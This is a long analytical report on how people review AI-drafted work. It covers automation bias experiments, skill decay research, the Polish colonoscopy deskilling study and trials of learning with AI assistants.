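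Some readers may have noticed a flaw and kept quiet. Those who saw the polished version were 2.5 times as likely to rate it as highly finalised and 18% less willing to give feedback. People often hold back criticism of something that looks finished. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removed the effect. Readers couldn't have learned from a label what a good proposal needs, so it probably made them look harder or feel freer to object. In signal detection terms, polish may have raised their threshold for flagging a problem more than it reduced their ability to see it.

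The evidence is mixed on whether fluent text makes small errors harder to spot. Reviewers of the emissions tables caught 82% of slips in a single number, but at least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians left a misspelled drug name in a reply. The fluent text around the typo may have hidden it, but the physicians also had more to do than the table reviewers, and some may have thought the typo too trivial to fix.

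Reviewers also probably find omissions harder to notice than false statements. If a draft says that a patient takes 10 milligrams of a drug, the doctor can check that against the medication list, but if the draft leaves the drug out, she has to think of it herself. To do that, she needs her own idea of what a complete reply would contain, which a well-organised draft can easily replace.

The experiments give only weak evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements. Polish reduced detection of Atlassian's missing plan slightly more than detection of the wrong measure, and 15 of 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, which Medical Economics describes as an omission. But these are single examples that differ in many other ways, and most physicians also missed the false or outdated statements. None of the experiments ran a proper test, which would omit a fact from some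 drafts, misstate the same fact in others, and compare how often reviewers notice.

### The effort of making a correction

Approving a draft usually takes one click, while rejecting it creates work. Beck and colleagues tested whether this matters by randomly assigning half their participants to type in the right figure whenever they said one was wrong, while the rest only had to say it was wrong.

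Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Beck and colleagues emphasise this result, but the same participants also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

This looks like another change in the flagging threshold, since objecting now takes extra work. The reviewer may also discover that the AI was right when she tries to find the correct number, which would explain the drop in false alarms.

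Whether the change is good depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose reviewers check four wrong figures and three right ones. If their hit rate falls by three percentage points and their false-alarm rate falls by almost nine, their overall accuracy rises by two points. An office that pays $10 for each false alarm and $500 for each error that gets through would still lose money.

Typing a number from a table is a small job compared with rewriting the cough reply or spending an afternoon on a large code change. The effect could well be bigger for those larger jobs, but this experiment didn't test that.

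Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The sum was small and few people could win it. A bonus also can't help reviewers who don't understand the rules, and the errors most people missed were ones that required understanding them.

### Would people have done better without AI?

When a reviewer misses two thirds of the errors in AI drafts, we need a comparison to know how much the AI draft adds to the problem. People also make errors when they write from scratch and miss errors in colleagues' work.

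*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

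The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given correct advice. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages understate the gap in the cases with flawed advice, because the first group received good advice in three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

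The trial shows that even doctors trained in AI do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with none. Doctors given correct recommendations may score 90.5% mainly because the recommendations are good. The researchers attribute the whole gap to automation bias, but part of it could arise because one group lacked the help that the other received. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning display with a newer version of ChatGPT, and all the doctors it compared also had AI advice available.

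Most of the other experiments have the same gap.

| Task | How much of the AI output was faulty | Comparison group | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to patients | 4 of 18 replies | None | Only how many errors got through |
| Checking emissions figures | 4 of the last 7 | People who didn't have to type corrections | The effect of extra effort |
| Marking an exercise | The only mark shown | Teachers told that a colleague set the mark | The effect of the AI label |
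| Rating mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | The same radiologists with correct suggestions | Wrong advice against right advice |
| Diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 | Physicians with correct advice | Wrong advice against right advice |
| Reviewing a proposal | The only proposal shown | Readers of the unpolished version | The effect of AI polish |

None of these studies had a group that did the whole task without a draft or a suggestion. In Atlassian's study, though, the people who read the rough proposal were reviewing something AI hadn't touched. The Greek teachers who thought a colleague had set the mark show that people defer to other people as well as to AI.

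An older experiment did include people who worked alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave realistic business problems to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On problems that suited GPT-4, the consultants who could use it did better work than those who couldn't. The researchers also designed one problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and on that problem the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current system might well solve that problem, but the result still shows that professionals can do worse with AI than without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar pattern in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice pushed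 their accuracy below baseline.

Whether AI helps overall then depends on how often it is wrong. If right advice raises a reviewer's accuracy by g points and wrong advice lowers it by l points, she does better with the AI as long as its error rate is below

g / (g + l)

Suppose right advice from an AI raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The advice improves her accuracy on average if the AI is wrong less than 20% of the time. A clinic whose AI is wrong 2% of the time would be much more accurate overall, but its doctors would still miss many of the AI's errors, and a few of those could be very serious.

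Most of the experiments had far higher error rates than that, since researchers need enough errors to count. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers in an office with good software might miss a larger share than the participants did. The sessions were also short. Participants in the emissions experiment spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the flight simulation described earlier, so a perfect record on three tables may be too short to make reviewers complacent.

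On the other hand, nobody in these simulations could harm a real patient or fail a real student, and people may take more care when the consequences are real. A doctor who has known a patient for years may also spot an error that a stranger would miss. Because a firm's miss rate could be higher or lower than in these simulations, it shouldn't assume that two thirds, or any other figure here, applies to it.

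Court filings show that serious misses also happen outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, which was not an independent check. Other courts have since dealt with similar filings. We can't use these filings to estimate how often lawyers miss such errors, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with AI and checked properly. Invented cases are also unusually easy to expose, since the other side will try to look them up. If an AI draft cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, the error may never be found.

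## How an expert's skill declines without practice

A doctor who defers to an AI draft may still know that lisinopril can cause a cough. After two years of approving drafts, she may have forgotten it for lack of practice, and a one-session experiment can't test for that. Psychologists have studied for over a century how skills fade, by training people, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again.

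### How much people lose, and how soon

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled studies of this kind. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

d = (average score after the break − average score straight after training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If d is −1, the average person after the break does worse than about 84% of people did straight after training.

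| Time without practice | Average d | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | about 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

These losses are large, but they don't grow steadily with longer breaks. People lost more after one to two weeks without practice than after one to three months, presumably because the studies in each row used different tasks. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the break and the average d, but without the three results from the first day it is about −0.07. The analysis is therefore good evidence that people lose skill when they stop practising, but poor evidence of how fast they lose it. Most of the results (88%) also came from laboratories.

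Arthur and colleagues report a d of −1.4 after more than a year, which means that the average person scored below about 92% of the newly trained people. In their discussion, they mistakenly write that people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, an error a manager could easily repeat. The d value doesn't tell us what percentage of her skill the average person has lost.

Later work found slower decline. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results on skills that involve some movement. Without practice, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers workplace-relevant training, found an average d of only −0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the decline and the length of the break.

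Many of these studies trained people only until they could do a task. A doctor with twenty years' experience has practised far beyond that point. Psychologists call this overlearning, and earlier reviews considered it one of the best protections against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found little difference between degrees of overlearning, but they had only 30 results to compare, and the degrees were similar. Experts probably lose skill more slowly than these averages suggest.

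### Thinking, handling and relearning

In Arthur's analysis, people lost more skill at tasks that depend on problem solving and decisions (d = −1.15) than at tasks that depend on strength and coordination (−0.75). Accuracy also declined much more (−1.00) than speed (−0.32). This is a concern for review, which requires accurate thinking.

Part of the gap between thinking and physical tasks may come from how researchers scored them. Researchers measured accuracy for 87% of the results on thinking tasks and 72% of those on physical tasks. Based on the averages above, this difference in scoring would account for only about 0.1 of the 0.4 gap.

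Arthur and colleagues expected the remaining gap because their analysis excluded studies in which people rehearsed the tasks mentally. Mental rehearsal slows forgetting, especially for thinking tasks, and is their main protection against it. A doctor who reads drafts about coughs all day gets at least some mental practice, so her loss may be smaller. Physical tasks may also provide more reminders. A pilot who drifts off course can see the needle move and correct course, while nothing on the page reminds the doctor to think of lisinopril.

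Relearning is usually quicker than learning something for the first time. Researchers measure the advantage as savings:

savings = (time to learn first − time to relearn) / time to learn first

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure called savings, the percentage by which relearning something takes less time than learning it did. If a doctor took ten hours to learn a set of drug side effects and now needs four to relearn them, her savings are 60%. Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and still had savings of about a fifth after a month. Experts relearning meaningful material would presumably save more. Someone who once knew the material can therefore fail a test and still be much closer to competence than a beginner with the same score.

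Skill loss is also harder to measure because people relearn during the test. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate loss from relearning. If a doctor answers twenty messages without AI drafts and misses drug side effects only in the first three, her average will look fine, but those three show what she would have missed on an ordinary day.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

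Airline pilots learned to fly by hand, but many now spend most of a flight supervising automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. Inattention and skill loss may therefore be connected, since a pilot who follows what the autopilot is doing gets some mental practice.

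Gan and Gan also describe two studies that linked hand-flying skill to recent practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' aircraft handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school.

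These results don't contradict Casner's, because a pilot's hand-flying can become less precise and still be good enough. But Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's studies compared different pilots instead of following the same ones as they practised less. Selecting pilots at random makes them representative of their airline, but it doesn't randomise how much they practise, and better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. For a firm, the most useful finding is that many years of experience are a poor substitute for recent practice.

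### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

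The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI was introduced, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the system.

| Centre | Adenoma found before | Adenoma found after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
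| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All four | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

The overall drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.0089). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

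The drop was uneven. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues warn that most endoscopists did too few procedures for reliable individual results. They suggest that regression to the mean could explain why rates fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, since a centre tends to do less well after an unusually good autumn. Regression to the mean explains the differences between centres better than it explains a fall across all four.

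The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. So the growths they missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones, but there were too few cases for this to be reassuring.

### What else could have lowered the detection rate

The adenoma detection rate is the share of all patients in whom endoscopists find an adenoma. It doesn't measure the share of actual cases they catch, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. If 40% did, a detection rate of 28.4% would mean the endoscopists caught 71% of cases, and a rate of 22.4% would mean they caught only 56%. But if only 31.5% of the later patients had an adenoma, the endoscopists would still have caught 71% of cases at the lower rate, with no loss of skill.

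The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, which should lower the rate. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The rate also fell in every group when patients were divided by the reason for their examination, although none of those drops was statistically significant by itself. However, the reason was unknown for 37% of patients, and adjustment can't remove the effect of unrecorded differences.

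Increased workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, including those done with AI. The later figure excludes the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Busy endoscopists may have examined each patient more quickly, but the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

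Detection was also lower than expected when endoscopists used the AI. In the busy months after its introduction, they found an adenoma in 186 of 734 colonoscopies with AI, or 25.3%. An earlier trial of this AI had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised the old rate of 28.4% to about 34%. If the endoscopists had only become worse at spotting growths, the AI should have made up for much of the loss by marking them. Hurried examinations or healthier patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. But so would carelessness about looking behind folds in the bowel, because the AI can only mark what the camera shows.

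This comparison also shows how a firm could misjudge its own software. If the centres had looked only at the later months, they would have seen 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it and concluded that the AI was a success. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made the endoscopists worse at working without it.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much over a short period for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise adenomas in three months, especially as they kept working without AI on many days.

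A change in effort or habit is more plausible, and the researchers favour this explanation. They suggest that relying on AI leaves clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. Endoscopists who get used to waiting for the software to mark something could keep doing so when it is off. The study can't show whether the endoscopists had picked up such a habit or lost some of their skill.

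### Criticism and a contrary result

The lead researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior." By December 2025, they were more cautious. In a reply to letters about the study, they described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for clinical studies to find out whether the effect was real.

In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool takes over part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and shift their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that anyone shifted their attention this way. If endoscopists had exposed more of the lining, we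 might have expected better results on days with AI.

Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in adenoma detection at a Japanese hospital between 2021 and 2023. The hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running total of each endoscopist's results to track whether detection improved or worsened. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept up their higher detection rates without it. Those who had started lower showed no significant change.

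In Poland, the centres with the highest rates lost the most, while in Japan the best endoscopists held steady for much longer. *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 response to critics, raises the possibility that the Japanese endoscopists learned from what the AI pointed out, but acknowledges that they all worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects hard to separate. The matching was also imperfect. Endoscopists found invasive cancer in 31 patients examined without AI and 16 examined with it, which the reply attributes mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. A null result from one hospital with this problem can't disprove the Polish result, but it shows that a decline isn't inevitable.

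*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which found higher detection with an AI device. The study measured how well endoscopists do with AI, and they could improve with it while getting worse without it. In June 2026 Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more studies were needed to confirm the effect on skill.

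The Japanese result is also a useful test of a common assumption about skill loss. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, build a mathematical model in which a worker's skill S changes at the rate

κ × [(1 − u) × M − S]

where M is her full potential, u is the share of her work that she does with AI, and κ sets the speed of learning and forgetting. Her skill stops changing when S = (1 − u) × M, so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half her potential. The Japanese endoscopists, who worked in a hospital with AI in half its rooms, don't seem to have been heading that way. Either they forget very slowly, or practice on half of their cases is enough to maintain most of the skill. The second possibility would be good news for firms, because it would mean that a modest amount of unaided work goes a long way.

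### Cancer specialists, accountants and the missing study

Caosun and Aral also describe a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues (2026). AI decision support made the specialists more productive at first, but their judgement gradually became duller, which Ehsan and colleagues called "intuition rust". The specialists' work was closer to reviewing AI drafts than colonoscopy is, because they were weighing a system's advice. Caosun and Aral's summary supports the idea that experts can lose judgement during ordinary use of AI, but firms can't get an expected rate of loss from it because it doesn't include how much the specialists' judgement declined or how anyone measured it.

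The accounting case is the closest to ordinary office work. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated system (conventional software, not AI) for more than ten years. When the company took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Scientific American reports. The software had evidently hidden the loss, because a manager looking at the accounts would have seen only the correct work that the accountants and the software produced together.

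Over ten years, a firm also replaces some of its staff, and the new hires may never have done the work by hand. People who are still learning raise different questions from experts like the Polish endoscopists, who were skilled before they began using AI.

These studies don't establish how reviewing AI drafts affects skill, because they examined other tasks. The AI in the colonoscopy studies marked spots on a screen, the pilots supervised an autopilot, and the accountants' software did routine work for them. A doctor who checks AI-drafted replies still reads about symptoms and drugs, but she seldom has to answer from memory.

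Arthur and colleagues found only slightly less skill loss when people had to recognise the right answer (d = −0.85) than when they had to recall it (−0.96). If the same is true of reviewers, a doctor who can no longer think of lisinopril might also struggle to notice that it is missing from a draft. But the people in those studies had stopped practising altogether, while a reviewer still uses some parts of the skill and neglects others.

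We don't know whether reading fifty competent replies a day refreshes a doctor's knowledge or lets it slowly decline. To find out, researchers would need to test doctors without drafts before the software arrives, test them again after several months of reviewing, and compare them with similar doctors who kept writing their own replies. None of the studies described here did this with AI drafts.

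## What AI drafts do to people still learning the work

A doctor whose first job is at a clinic where software drafts every reply may never develop the skill to write them herself. Ke and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling" in a paper on medical education.

When a trainee writes a reply from scratch, she has to think of possible causes, look for them in the record and choose between them, and a senior colleague can tell her what she missed. This practice teaches her what a complete reply includes, which she needs to know to spot omissions. If she starts from a finished draft, she can approve it without making any of those decisions.

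Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which lasts and carries over to new problems. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall things and correct their own errors, often produces more durable learning. A tool that takes over the hard parts can therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

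Failure to learn is also harder to detect than loss of skill. When experts lose skill, their unaided scores fall, but beginners' unaided scores may rise every month and still end up lower than they would have if they had learned without AI. To measure that shortfall, researchers need to compare these beginners with similar ones who didn't use AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, paid 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code, and debugging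 (finding out why code fails).

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large (d = 0.738) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, but everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

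Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. They were new to Trio but already knew how to program. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the result may apply to experienced staff who switch to a new tool. It is weaker evidence about people learning to program for the first time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so the finding is tentative. A plausible explanation is that both groups had code to read, but the programmers without AI got more practice at fixing it. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. This is worrying for firms that want people to review AI-written code, because reviewers need to find its faults.

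Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
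| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and better or more curious ones may ask better questions. The 86% average comes from only two people, so it is very weak evidence. People who retyped the AI's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as people who pasted it, so firms may gain little by requiring retyping.

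In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT had more trouble remembering even their own programs. Right after the session, 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 22 of the 26 students who worked without it. At the second test, 12 of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the others. But the students without ChatGPT had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes against 5.9), which may explain part of the difference. In the Trio experiment, both groups took about equally long, so time can't explain much of the gap there.

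### Three trials with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. The second trial was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

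| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided, after using AI | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could get the answers from the assistant. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed the weakest members of the control group but probably left most of the weakest members of the AI group in the trial.

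This could explain the whole gap. If the AI group began with the same share of people who should have been excluded (26%), about 44 of them were still among the 185 whose results counted. Suppose those 44 solved none of the final problems and the other 141 did as well as the control group. The AI group's average would then be

141 × 0.74 / 185 ≈ 0.56

even if using AI had done no harm at all. The assumption is extreme, but the actual figure was 0.57.

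Liu and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in the second trial. Everyone solved three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared, and only those results and an attention check determined who was excluded. The excluded shares of the two groups were similar, at 11.7% and 12.9%. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap is a much better estimate and is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The control group also had a sidebar that disappeared before the final problems, so the surprise of a changed screen probably doesn't explain the effect.

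The evidence that AI makes people give up more easily is weaker. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading trial but could easily be due to chance in the second fractions trial (p = 0.239). Participants also knew that their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to struggle with a hard problem.

The gap is more likely to come from a difference in practice than from forgetting, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just worked through 11 problems, with corrections, while many people in the AI group had only asked for answers. Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in the second trial how they had used the AI. The 189 who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems, and the 82 who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%.

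It seems that asking the AI for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't, but people chose which to ask for, so the groups may already have differed. A third group, the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group. They'd had no more help than the control group, so the AI is unlikely to explain their higher score. They were probably better at fractions or more willing to try. The groups had done about equally well on the three fractions at the start, but three problems measure ability only roughly, and motivation even less well.

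*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The help may not have caused this difference, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it.

### Students with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AI in ordinary lessons with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with textbooks and notes. Others used either GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

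With GPT Base, students did 48% better than the textbook group during practice and 17% worse in the exam. With GPT Tutor, they did 127% better during practice and about the same in the exam. The guided version therefore largely prevented the harm, but despite doing much better in practice, the students who used it ended up no better at maths than those who used a textbook.

Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that most GPT Base users just asked for the answer, and that the answer was right only 51% of the time. A current system would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students would copy fewer wrong answers, but they would still be copying. GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions, while GPT Base's did not, so we can't tell how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from its hints and how much from its accuracy.

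The students misjudged their own progress. GPT Base users thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better. The Trio programmers were more realistic, since those who used AI reported learning less.

Most of these tests came within minutes of the practice. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, however, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. A gap can evidently last for weeks after people stop using the tool.

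### People who learned more with AI

Other students have learned more with AI than without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that students who could use AI during a study session did better on a test afterwards. Fan reports a gain of 0.27 standard deviations in this trial, whose 211 participants all took the test without AI. The session alone raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations. A smaller gain from AI remained a week later.

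Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules in the first test. When the researchers left out the rule-breakers, the estimated gain was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how they identified those students. Cheating may therefore have inflated the result somewhat, but it doesn't account for all of the gain.

The best workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-service agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. With the software, the agents resolved about 15% more issues on average. During outages, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. This suggests they had learned from the software, because agents who had only been copying its suggestions should have slowed to their old speed.

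These agents did a job much like reviewing AI drafts, and they seem to have learned from it. But working faster during an outage doesn't show that an agent can spot a bad suggestion, because an agent can pick up good phrases and standard solutions from the software without learning when they don't apply.

In other office work, gains made with AI haven't always lasted once people worked without it. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better afterwards on their own. In another, AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science, but they couldn't keep it up without the AI. Even if AI helps a firm's weaker staff most, the firm can't infer that they are learning. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised trial of customer service at Alibaba, found that the assistant helped weaker agents most while they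 had it, but left long-run learning or deskilling to future research.

Calculators are the usual historical comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses of classroom studies, one from 1986 covering 79 studies and one from 2003 covering 54, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. These findings are a good reason not to assume that every tool that saves mental effort makes people worse at thinking. How far they apply to AI drafts depends partly on whether students could use their calculators in the final tests, which the paper doesn't report.

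A calculator also leaves more of the problem to the student than a chatbot does. She has to decide which numbers to divide, whereas she can paste a whole question into a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that AI might break the pattern because it takes over composition as well as the storage and calculation that older tools took over. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support.

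### Answers, feedback and reasons to learn

The good and bad results differ most obviously in who makes the first attempt. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In this trial the person wrote and the AI reviewed, whereas a doctor who approves an AI draft is the reviewer.

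But withholding answers isn't enough to make people learn. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also described by Fan, the odds of a revision were about three times as high when feedback told students what to do as when it only asked them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflection prompts. Explanations can help too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an older experiment with 274 people, in which help written by ChatGPT raised maths scores by 17%, compared with 1.85% with no help.

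AI help can also reduce the feedback people learn from. In the fractions trials, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People with the assistant made fewer mistakes during practice, so they saw fewer corrections. Similarly, the Trio programmers learned less about debugging when the AI helped them avoid most of the errors. Customer-service agents, by contrast, soon find out from the customer whether a suggested reply helped. That may be part of why they learned, though nobody has tested this by withholding the customers' reactions.

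Incentives don't explain the differences in results as clearly. The fractions participants had no reason to care about learning. The Turkish students did, because the exam counted towards their grades, but their practice work counted too, which gave them a reason to copy answers. The Trio programmers knew that a quiz was coming, but they also had instructions to work as fast as they could, for a flat fee of $150. A junior employee with 60 drafts in her queue is in much the same position. She may want to learn, but she also has a reason to hurry, because her manager can see the queue.

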